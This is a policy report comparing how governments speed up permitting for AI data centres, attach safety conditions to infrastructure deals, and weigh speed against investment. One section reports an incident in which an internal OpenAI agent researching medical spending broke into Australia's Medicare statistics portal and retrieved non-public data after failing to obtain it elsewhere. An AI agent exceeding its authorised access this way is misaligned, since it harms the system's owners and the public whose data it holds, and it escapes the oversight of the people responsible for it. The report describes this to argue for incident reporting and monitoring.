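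Some critics think the cap on permits will make little difference. In *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, Markeviciute points to a shortage of certified builders and to the new sustainability requirements that come with the zones.

### Where the two proposals stand

Neither is law, but member states agreed their position on the assessments regulation on 30 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). They want longer time limits than the Commission proposed, a closed list of strategic projects, and changes to the rule on late arguments to make it comply with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). These changes would soften some of the features that objectors disliked most.

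The European Parliament adopted its position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions. The only detailed account is Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, an AI-written summary on a site that follows EU votes. It reports that the centre-right passed the text with the votes of parties further to the right, and that the member responsible for the report abstained. The Socialists voted against it because the text calls for revising the EU's two main nature conservation laws. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of December, wants a deal by then, which would be very quick because talks are only now beginning.

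The Cloud and AI Development Act is further behind, and Arthur Cox expects its adoption no earlier than 2027 or 2028. Public debate about it seems to centre on foreign cloud companies. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are pushing to rely on them less, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that those who consider the proposal discriminatory are mostly non-EU companies and groups. The permit rules have had less attention. No developer has used either procedure, so claims about their effects are forecasts.

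### Energy and water figures that the public cannot see

Since 2024, operators of European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use, water use and other indicators to an EU database. The rule that set up the database makes each site's figures confidential, and the Commission publishes only combined figures for countries and for the EU. Microsoft lobbied for this confidentiality, according to the Investigate Europe reporting that SOMO cites.

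The rule would matter more in the zones, because the Commission wants states to use the same indicators when they set sustainability requirements for data centres there. Neighbours could then read the requirements but not the figures that show whether a data centre meets them.

Operators argue that competitors could use consumption data to tell how busy a site is, but annual totals published months later would reveal little. Google already publishes water figures for many of its own data centres. An environmental impact assessment would partly make up for the secrecy, because the developer's study is public and must describe expected energy and water use. But the study gives only predictions, and where officials decide that no assessment is necessary, the public may see neither predicted nor actual figures.

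### The United States

American federal law requires an environmental review only when a federal agency acts, for example by lending money, leasing land or issuing certain permits. A company that builds on private land with private money may need no federal review. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 can therefore speed up only part of what a developer has to do.

The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, along with the power lines, substations, chips and equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of several cabinet secretaries selects it. Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants for data centres can qualify too, but the order does not mention wind or solar.

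An agency creates a categorical exclusion by establishing that a class of actions normally has no significant environmental effect, consulting the White House's environmental council and publishing the exclusion. When a project later comes in, an official checks that it belongs to the class and that nothing unusual, such as a protected species on the site, calls for a closer look. The official may finish in days and does not have to consult the public. The order directs agencies to look for existing exclusions and create new ones for qualifying projects. Projects with federal aid below half their cost do not need even an exclusion.

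Exclusions are sensible for small, repetitive work, such as replacing equipment in an existing substation. They are harder to defend for a class of projects defined by large size. Two 150 MW data centres may have very different effects if one cools its chips with scarce groundwater and the other uses a closed loop of recycled water.

Agencies have acted on several parts of the order:

- The Energy Department named four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, the day after Trump signed it.
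- The Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2025 that it would let developers begin some construction before they had an air-quality permit.
- The Army Corps of Engineers, which controls building in wetlands and streams, added data centres in January 2026 to the examples under a general permit for commercial development. A project that destroys more than half an acre of water or wetland still needs its own permit.

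Federal departments had also rewritten their review procedures a few weeks before the order, after the White House withdrew the shared rules. Many of the new procedures no longer require officials to invite comments on a draft study. This change probably matters more to the public than the order does, since it also affects projects that still get a full review.

States can keep requiring reviews regardless of what the president orders. Officials in Imperial County, California, decided that the land's industrial zoning already allowed a planned data centre of about 330 MW. California requires an environmental review only when officials have a real choice about whether to approve a project, so under the county's reading there would be no review. The neighbouring City of Imperial sued, and in September 2026 a California court required a full review. The county had skipped the review entirely,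 under ordinary zoning law and without federal help.

### Britain's zones and the missing assessments

DSIT has published no environmental or social assessment of the AI Growth Zones programme or of the individual zones, so Spotlight on Corruption asks for both. The government replies that the local planning system covers the effects on communities.

The reply is partly right, because residents can object when a company applies for planning permission, and councils can refuse.

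Each council considers only the application in front of it. No council has the job of adding up the zones' carbon emissions or asking whether a zone would do less harm in another region. If four zones each reach the minimum of 500 MW and the North East reaches its planned 1.1 GW, the five zones will need more than 3 GW, about 50% more than all of Britain's data centres can use today. Plans can also change after a zone is designated, as they did in Lanarkshire, where a grid connection replaced the promised on-site renewables. In effect, the government announces zones before their sites are checked, and nobody checks the programme as a whole.

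Spotlight on Corruption also complains that businesses dominate access to ministers. This is easy to test, because departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The lists are a limited guide to influence, though, because they give only the organisation's name and a few words on the subject, and leave out most of what companies discuss with officials. Companies with a project to promote also have more reason to ask for a meeting than residents who have not yet heard of it. An imbalance in meetings would matter less if residents had another chance to comment before ministers chose the zones. DSIT invited expressions of interest early in 2025 from councils and companies that might want a zone, but not from people who might live beside one.

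### Consultation in other countries

Ireland consulted the public before it allowed new data centres to connect to the grid around Dublin again, where the grid operator had in effect stopped connecting them. In February 2025 the energy regulator published draft rules for future connections and invited comments, and it issued the final rules in December. New data centres must provide generation or batteries that match their demand, and must eventually cover 80% of their annual consumption with new renewable power from Ireland. The process took ten months, but the rules apply to every later applicant, so objectors do not have to argue about the grid again for each site.

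Canada consulted much faster on a wider subject. In October 2025 the federal government gave the public 30 days to comment on its whole national AI strategy, in what it called a "sprint". The public knew about it, since more than 11,000 people responded, but a month gives a volunteer group little time to study water or power use. Civil society groups thought the month was too short and the questions were too friendly to industry, and organised their own consultation.

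Canada can also approve projects before settling their conditions. Under the Building Canada Act of June 2025, the cabinet can list a project as being in the national interest. The law then treats the findings needed for the project's federal permits as already made in its favour, and a minister sets the conditions afterwards. The government must consult affected Indigenous peoples before listing a project. The Act is not specific to data centres.

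In the Australian state of New South Wales, the state government rather than the local council decides on large data centres. Developers must prepare an environmental impact statement, and the public has at least 28 days to comment on it. In 2025 the state set up an Investment Delivery Authority to guide projects worth more than A$1 billion through the process. If the authority only coordinates departments, the public keeps the same rights, but it is harder for planners to refuse a project that another arm of the same government has already endorsed.

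Brazil created a special environmental licence in 2025 for projects that the federal government names as strategic. The developer must still produce a full impact study, and the licensing authority has 12 months to decide. Brazil's best-known data centre dispute arose under older state rules. Ceará's environment agency accepted a simplified report for a data centre at Caucaia that TikTok is to use. The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, say nobody consulted them properly.

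| Regime | What happens to the check | Way of saving time |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on assessments (proposed) | Deadlines, combined procedures and fewer assessments of extensions | Narrows it and runs parts in parallel |
| EU acceleration zones (proposed) | The state assesses the zone before it issues a baseline permit | Does it in advance, though perhaps after designation |
| US Executive Order 14318 | No individual study for excluded classes or for projects with limited federal aid | Omits it |
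| Imperial County | Officials treated approval as automatic | Omitted it until the court ruled |
| UK AI Growth Zones | Planners review the buildings after ministers have chosen the zone | Postpones it, and omits the national part |
| Building Canada Act | Approval in principle first, conditions later | Postpones it |
| Ceará's licence for Caucaia | A simplified report instead of a full study | Narrows it |

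### Reviewing a zone or reviewing a project

Reviewing a whole zone in advance can be better than reviewing each project. Officials can compare several places while they still have a choice, whereas when they review one application they mostly look for ways to reduce harm at a site already chosen. They can also add up the water and power that ten data centres would use. Companies then share one study instead of each paying for its own survey of the same bat population.

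The United States has tried reviewing land in advance for solar power. In 2012 the Interior Department finished a joint review of federal land in six south-western states and marked out 17 solar zones. In 2015 it approved three projects in the Dry Lake zone in Nevada after about ten months, which it said was less than half the usual time. Many of the other zones attracted little interest from developers, so much of the advance work went unused.

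Officials can roughly predict how a solar farm will affect a piece of desert, but a data centre's effects depend on its cooling, its generators and whether it makes its own power, all of which may change before construction begins. The Commission's plan to set maximum sizes for each zone would help, though limits on water use, generator emissions and noise would help more.

Fewer people also respond to a consultation on a zone than to one on a specific building. A few developers and national charities may respond, while residents notice only when construction starts and it is too late to object. Salvatore d'Ambrosio, whose argument AI Policy Bulletin (2026) summarises, wants the EU to give towns in the zones a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. According to the same summary, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth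 about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That count mixes brief delays with cancellations, and it does not show that better consultation would have won the opponents over.

### Saved months that return in court

A government that cuts a review too short may lose the time it saved to a lawsuit. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then Britain's housing secretary, approved a 90 MW data centre near Iver in Buckinghamshire after officials had decided that it did not need an environmental impact assessment. Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the approval. In January 2026 the government conceded that the approval should not stand, because officials had relied on promises to limit environmental harm without making sure that the permission made them binding.

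Small procedural shortcuts can lose more time than they save. In December 2023 Prince William County in Virginia rezoned more than 2,000 acres for data centres. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing, which would have taken a few more days. An appeal followed.

Thorough review does not prevent lawsuits either. Apple announced an €850 million data centre at Athenry in the west of Ireland in February 2015 and received permission in August 2016 after a full review. Two objectors went to court, and the High Court rejected their case in October 2017, but Apple gave up the project the following May while an appeal was pending. A faster court would have helped more than a shorter review, which is a reason to favour the Commission's plan to put these cases on an existing fast track without limiting the arguments objectors can make.

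Suppose, for illustration, that a shorter review saves six months and losing in court adds eighteen months of delay. The shorter review then saves time on average unless it raises the chance of losing by more than 33 percentage points. Trimming a review that remains complete probably raises the risk by much less. Leaving the review out, as Imperial County did, or deciding without good reason that a project needs none, as at Iver, may well raise it by more, because a judge can easily see that a study is missing. Developers therefore have their own reason to prefer a short assessment to none. The calculation leaves out any harm the project causes, and this omission matters most where nobody can afford to sue.

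European states could provide the most useful evidence by publishing every screening decision for a data centre, with the reasons. Outsiders could then see how many projects get no assessment, how large they are, and whether the number rises after the new rules take effect. Researchers could also compare each project's predicted water use, noise and emissions with measurements taken after it opens, though this would require an end to the secrecy rule. If the predictions are as accurate for quickly reviewed sites as for slowly reviewed ones, shortening the reviews does little harm. In Britain, DSIT could publish whatever advice it received on whether the Growth Zones programme needed an environmental assessment, which the law requires for some government plans that set the framework for later planning decisions. The advice would show whether officials decided against an assessment or never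 considered one.

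## Do the deals carry AI safety conditions?

In his last week as president, Joe Biden signed an order that would have required developers on federal land to meet conditions on the AI itself, such as guarding model files and letting government scientists test the models. President Trump revoked it six months later. The British government never included such conditions in its growth zone criteria. It signed memoranda in which AI companies promise some of the same cooperation but can stop at any time.

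### The American lease terms

Under Executive Order 14141, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites to lease for "frontier" AI data centres, meaning ones that could produce models near or beyond the state of the art. As far as the law and national security allowed, the leases would include these terms:

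- Security. The developer follows cyber, physical and supply-chain standards chosen by the government. These protect everything on the site, including model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.
- Testing. The owner or operator signs a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, so that the two can evaluate models for national security and other significant risks.
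- Investors. The developer reports who is financing the site and the models on it, and limits the role of anyone the departments object to on national security grounds.
- Government use. The developer joins in regular assessments of what its models mean for national security, and offers them to the government on terms no worse than the market's.

The testing term would have covered any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, including unreleased models. It was still fairly weak. The lease would have required the developer to sign a memorandum, but the order left open when the testers would get a model and what would happen if they found something dangerous. None of the ten lease terms required a developer to report incidents, though the security standards might have added that duty.

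Biden's officials did not expect these terms to cause delays. Companies would have had 30 days to apply with details of their financing, planned training work and security measures. The departments were to announce the winners by the end of June 2025, with permits by the end of that year and data centres at full capacity by the end of 2027. This plan was close to quick approval with binding conditions, but Trump revoked the order three weeks after the date for announcing winners, before any data centre had opened under it, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

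Part of the order had lost its basis much earlier, because its security standards were supposed to draw on guidelines from Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day in office, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which eases environmental review. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revokes Biden's infrastructure order in a single sentence and contains nothing on model security, testing or incident reports.

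The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did include climate requirements, and developers would have found it expensive to match their electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean power, as it required. But the complaint does not apply to the order's terms on model weights and testing, which may have been dropped only because they were in the same document. If the administration had wanted to keep them, though, it could have copied four paragraphs into the new order.

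Agencies can still write such terms into individual leases because Trump's order doesn't change their legal powers. Each developer's model security obligations on federal land therefore now depend on its lease.

### Britain's memoranda

DSIT signed three memoranda with leading AI companies in 2025, and all three are voluntary and not legally binding.

The first is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February. Anthropic agreed to continue its research with the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, on the capabilities and security risks of AI. Infrastructure appears only as a subject the two sides might explore.

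In July, DSIT published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which has separate sections on infrastructure and security. The infrastructure work "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". The security work may include joint safety research and a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither section depends on the other, so OpenAI could have joined a zone without sharing any information.

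Google made the most concrete safety promise in the three documents. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in December, the company promises the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for the memorandum's 36-month term. The promise does not specify whether testers see a model before its release, or how much of it they see. On the day DSIT published the text, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a further memorandum between DeepMind and the Institute on basic safety research.

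The Google memorandum also states that signing it will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for government business. That rule makes sense for a tender, since a supplier of office software should not win because another of its teams allows testing. It is less relevant to growth zones, where DSIT could offer every company the same deal of faster access to power in return for testing.

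There is a case for keeping safety testing separate from infrastructure deals. If OpenAI's work with the Institute had been a condition of Stargate UK, the company could have dropped both when it paused the project. Companies may also show more to testers they invite than to inspectors they have to admit. But voluntary access is least reliable when the government most needs it. For example, a company rushing out a model it has doubts about can delay or refuse testing without breaking any agreement.

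Governments have also covered both subjects in agreements with each other. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain sets out plans to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and to bring the two countries' testing institutes closer together. Closer cooperation could improve the tests, but it does not oblige any company to submit a model.

### Australia and Anthropic

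Australia followed the British pattern in April 2026 with a memorandum under which Anthropic will hold technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute about new capabilities and risks (Australian Government, 2026). The Institute was still being set up in late May, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

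Anthropic also says it will align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centre developers. This commitment is closer to a condition on infrastructure than anything in the British texts, but it has no legal effect, and the memorandum gives Anthropic no preference in grants, procurement or regulatory decisions.

By September Anthropic had a local partner for a 2.16 GW data centre in Queensland. The project needed approval from the state and from Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI had partnered with the Australian company NextDC on a 612 MW site in Sydney, which was also awaiting approval. Such approvals can carry binding terms, so the state and federal governments still had leverage when they learned about the Medicare breach.

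### What a duty to notify would have changed

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

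| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government | At least 29 days | A deadline for notification |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A named contact and rules for passing on a warning |

Australia already gives firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from that date, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI explained in its email that anyone could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI knew about this flaw throughout those 26 days, while the people who could fix it were unaware of it.

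A deadline would not have shortened the first and longest delay, because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To shorten that stage, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they work, a rule that would be much harder to write and check.

The government was largely responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took almost 36 hours to look at the message. After they confirmed the flaw, other officials still had to be told. OpenAI could have phoned instead. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) criticised both the timing and the method of disclosure as inadequate in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government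 arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It also found that the government's own procedures were not designed for an incident of this kind.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. A narrower reporting law could therefore have missed the case. In December 2025 the federal auditor recommended requiring breached companies to tell Services Australia about incidents involving Medicare or welfare numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI would have had nothing to report under that rule.

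### The argument for general law

The breach also supports the main argument against putting safety duties into data centre deals. OpenAI's Sydney site was still waiting for approval in September, so the agent must have been running somewhere else, and a notification clause that covered only models on that site would not have applied. General law applies to the company wherever its servers are.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. A company cannot avoid these rules by building its data centre in another country, whereas a state that puts strict terms into its site contracts may lose developers to a neighbour.

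Putting safety conditions in the deals also raises practical objections. A commercial data centre may host thousands of customers' models, and its owner usually cannot see what they are. The contract stays the same when the customers change. The officials who negotiate over land and power know little about testing AI, and five zones could each end up with different rules.

These objections are strongest for an ordinary cloud site and weakest for a campus that one AI company uses to train its own models. Biden's order avoided most of them by limiting the duties to frontier sites and assigning the testing to specialists. Security also depends partly on how the building is run, because model files are easier to steal if the landlord hires careless guards or lets contractors move through the halls unsupervised. A law aimed at the model's developer may not cover the landlord.

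General law can also have gaps. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that it does not cover an internal agent like the Medicare one, though the Commission might disagree. The American lease terms would have covered an unreleased model at a federal site.

Australia had no general law of this kind when the breach happened, but it is now writing one. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes planned standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. A new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models,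 according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not yet set the penalties, and the legislation is due in 2027.

If parliament passes the law, Australia loses little by approving the Sydney and Queensland sites without safety terms, because the companies will have to comply anyway. If the bill stalls or is weakened, perhaps under pressure from Washington, which has already objected to Australian rules for technology companies, the government will have missed its best chance to ask for them. The PM&C review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. Until the national law takes effect, a temporary clause in the approvals could require each company to report any incident that affects Australia, wherever in its operations the incident occurs.

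Deal terms matter more in Britain, which has no general law on frontier AI and no bill before Parliament. But DSIT's help goes mostly to landlords and developers, while the safety duties would fall on their customers, such as OpenAI, which was to be a customer at Cobalt Park. DSIT could require landlords in growth zones to rent more than a certain number of chips only to customers that agree to testing by the AI Security Institute. A landlord may not know what its customers run, but it knows how many chips they rent. Developers would object that the clause drives away the customers they need in order to borrow, and they might be right at a site that has no tenants yet.

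## Does speed win the investment?

Some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium because the German grid is congested, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. This is one of the few known cases of a country losing data centres through delay. But the delay comes from a queue for power, which German officials could not have shortened by skipping a check on a company's accounts or owners.

Developers care a great deal about time. When the Gulf deals were announced in May 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *AI Arrives in the Middle East* that Europe could have relieved the shortage of American data centre power, but that power shortages and slow permitting had held it back. But governments that relax their checks to win investment also assume that the checks cause much of the delay and that developers leave because of them.

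### What holds data centres up

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, so these steps explain little of the 20-month gap between the fastest and slowest countries. The researchers have moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States, and their figure for connecting to India's grid is based largely on two sites.

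Most of the wait is for electricity and the equipment that supplies it. The Carnegie researchers also collected the figures below, except for the row on chips, which is based on the dates of the Abu Dhabi deal.

| Cause of delay | Recent waiting time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in Britain | About three years in Scotland, five or more in some other places |
| Large transformers in North America | More than two years on average and up to five, against one year before the pandemic |
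| Large gas turbines | Two to three years or more |
| On-site power in the United States | One to two years |
| Advanced chips for G42 | Six months from the deal to the first licence, with only a first batch delivered 14 months after the deal |
| Permit for gas turbines at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | Two weeks |

Many of these steps overlap, so the figures show how long each one takes but not its share of the total delay. One project gives a better idea of that share. Samsung SDS, Samsung's technology services arm, announced a 60 MW data centre in the Korean city of Gumi in January 2026. The city approved it in late August, and the company expects to finish by the end of 2028, as Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. Approval came about seven months into a three-year project, and the company presumably spent some of those seven months preparing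 its application.

Checks cost less if they overlap with slower work. In the formula for when checking first is worthwhile, the cost of delay should include only the months that a check adds to the whole project. Officials can spend three months reviewing a company's finances without delaying the project if engineers need longer than that to build a substation. If everything else is ready, the same three months cost a 100 MW American site about $178 million, or 1.8% of its lifetime value, in the Carnegie model.

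France has some sites where paperwork could be the last obstacle. It has identified four sites near power stations that can get almost immediate grid connections. It has also finished the land permitting for twelve data centre sites in advance, so developers can start sooner there without the state skipping that check.

Changing the rules for connecting to the grid can save more time than shortening reviews. In much of the United States, a new power plant can't connect until engineers have strengthened the lines around it. Texas lets the plant connect first and limits its output when the lines are full. Connections there take two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere.

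### Abu Dhabi before and during the war

The comparison that advocates of speed find most useful is between the UAE and the United States. In its July 2026 analysis, Just Security reports that the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre before the war with Iran, against about two years in the United States. Two of its writers also worked on the Carnegie model, which makes the Emirati site worth 3.5% more than the American one over its life. The analysis then asks what the war does to that lead. The Carnegie paper gives the results for a short war and a long one:

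| | Before the war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added construction delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in building costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance each year, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

Just Security uses the short-war assumptions and calls them relatively conservative, but the insurance rate they assume looks optimistic. The Carnegie paper cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value, ten times the rate in the short-war case. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of a site.

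The model's assumption that every country earns the same for its computing power matters even more. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's pre-war lead. The researchers found that Google and Amazon charged 23% more to rent one older type of Nvidia chip in South Korea than in most of the other countries. If value kept rising with revenue at the same rate, that premium would add nearly 40% to a Korean site's value, whereas being 16 months slower than the United States would reduce it by about 7%. The calculation is crude, and new data centres would push the price down, but it helps explain why investors still go to a slow country. In July 2026 the Korean internet company Naver announced a $10 billion expansion in Sejong, funded mostly by Brookfield and Nvidia, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA*.

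*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, finds that building and running a 100 MW site costs about the same in the UAE as in the United States. The paper did not model differences in connection times, partly because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE. It suggests that American companies may be going there for subsidies, for other business that the investment makes possible, or as a hedge against delays at home.

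The UAE has shown that it can build quickly. G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus and is beginning to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It reached this stage by December 2026, 19 months after the governments announced the campus, despite Iranian strikes on other data centres in the country. If testing takes a few months, the site will open close to the 22-month estimate.

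American security vetting was one of the slowest parts of the deal, but it did not drive the project away. G42 kept building while it waited for chips. It had few other places to get chips as good, so Washington could make it wait with little risk of losing the deal. A middle power that offers land and electricity takes a greater risk by delaying, because other countries offer them too.

It is less certain who will use the buildings. OpenAI is supposed to be the main customer, but no signed lease for the campus has been confirmed. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company's November agreements in Abu Dhabi cover energy, investment and public services. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for a 10 GW campus in Ohio.

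Lee also reports that funds in the region are discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, it will be hard to tell whether OpenAI came to Abu Dhabi for quick construction or for capital.

### Announced and operating capacity

Governments and developers have announced far more capacity than anyone has built. Oxford Economics' *The UK's data centre boom* counts 6.2 GW of new capacity planned in the UK by 2030. South Korea has launched an alliance of ministries and companies to coordinate 18.4 GW of AI data centres, according to w.media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance* (2026).

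| Place | Announced | Built or operating |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.2 GW of new data centres by 2030 | 1.8 GW operating, 0.24 GW under construction |
| UAE | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | 0.2 GW built and being tested |
| South Korea | 18.4 GW | No major AI site known by June 2026 |
| Australia | About 2.8 GW at the sites planned for OpenAI and Anthropic | No major AI site known by June 2026 |
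| EU | Up to five gigafactories of about 100,000 chips each | No construction by June 2026 |

The British figures cover data centres of every kind, while the other figures cover only AI sites. A gap also doesn't prove that a plan has failed, because at the average British pace, a site announced in January 2025 would not open until late 2027.

The EU's gigafactory scheme is the best example of a slow public procedure. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025 and was still preparing its formal call for proposals in December. By then OpenAI's site at Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, as many as one gigafactory is meant to have. But the Commission was designing a subsidy programme, which takes longer than approving a building that a company wants to pay for itself.

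### Britain after the October Budget

British developers completed a record 231 MW of data centre capacity in 2025, according to the property firm Savills (2026). At that rate they would need 27 years to build the 6.2 GW that Oxford Economics expects by 2030. They completed 48 MW in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to finish about 66 MW more by the end of the year, according to Savills research reported in Specification Online's *UK data centre take-up continues to concentrate on London* (2026). That would bring the 2026 total to about half that of 2025.

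The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the Data Centre Covenant and its priority grid access in the October 2026 Budget. The next day the research group Science Works reported that only 13% of planned British capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that one contributor concluded "demand for UK compute might be low too".

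Planning permission does not seem to be the main obstacle for many of these projects. The construction data company Glenigan found 29 data centres that already had permission and were due to start in 2026, according to Data Centre Review's *The UK's data centre pipeline continues to soar* (2026).

Weak demand is hard to tell apart from slow grid connections, because a customer is unlikely to sign without a date for electricity. Microsoft left Loughton over power, so a faster connection might have kept it, but OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation when it paused Stargate UK. Priority on the grid helps a developer with a waiting customer but does little for one with weak demand.

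### Firmus and the site at Lane Cove

Australia has had two failures that quicker approval would not have prevented. In one, Firmus, an AI data centre company with a site in Tasmania, abandoned a share sale in October 2026 that would have valued it at about A$44 billion. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *AI data centre frenzy* that investors baulked at that price, which was 880 times the unproven company's revenue of A$50 million. Firmus may still raise money privately or at a lower price. But investors turned it down after checking it at the last minute, and a government that had rushed to back it because of that valuation would have had reason to regret it.

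In Lane Cove, a Sydney suburb, 374 residents stopped a A$1.2 billion AI data centre that the property company Goodman planned to build close to their homes. Goodman will build in another suburb, so Australia apparently kept the investment. When a developer threatens to leave, a national government needs to know how far away it would move, since the country loses almost nothing if the project only moves across the city.

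### South Korea's empty tenders

South Korea has the best evidence that a government can drive investors away. In 2025 it invited companies to help build a National AI Computing Centre outside the Seoul region, at a cost of up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.8 billion). Several of the terms put companies off:

- The state would own 51% of the joint company.
- If the joint company were wound up, its private partners would have to buy the state's shares, with interest.
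- Korean-made chips were to make up as much as half of the total by 2030.

The three mobile operators and the internet companies Naver and Kakao came to the briefing, but nobody bid by the May deadline. The Ministry of Science and ICT reopened the tender on the same terms from 2 to 13 June, and again nobody bid. An industry insider said there was "no merit in participating under such conditions", according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*.

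The ministry gave way on all three terms when it reopened the tender in September. It cut the public stake to below 30%, removed the buy-back duty and dropped the quota for Korean chips. It also raised the tax credit for such investments from 1–10% to 15–25% and offered up to 2.5 trillion won in state-backed finance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. This time one group bid, led by Samsung SDS and including Naver's cloud business and Kakao. It signed the agreements in May 2026, and work began at Haenam, in the south-west, on 3 August.

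This is a problem for anyone who favours quick approval with binding conditions, because conditions can drive away more bidders than checks do. The buy-back duty worked much like a clawback. In the formula's terms, the state tried to reduce its possible loss but made losing the investor almost certain.

The tenders are weaker evidence against the checks themselves. Samsung SDS's group still had to pass technical, policy and financial reviews and get approval for an investment from a state fund, according to *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (An, 2026), a Korean news report on the start of construction. In October 2025 the ministry expected to decide by the end of the year (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea $1.4bn AI compute project set to make progress*). The decision took about five months longer, but the group did not withdraw.

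It is also unclear which change attracted the bidder, because the ministry relaxed every disputed term at once and added money. The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* gives two other reasons why the first round drew no applications. Companies doubted that there would be steady demand, and some were waiting for the new government that took office after the June presidential election. The second reason no longer applied by September.

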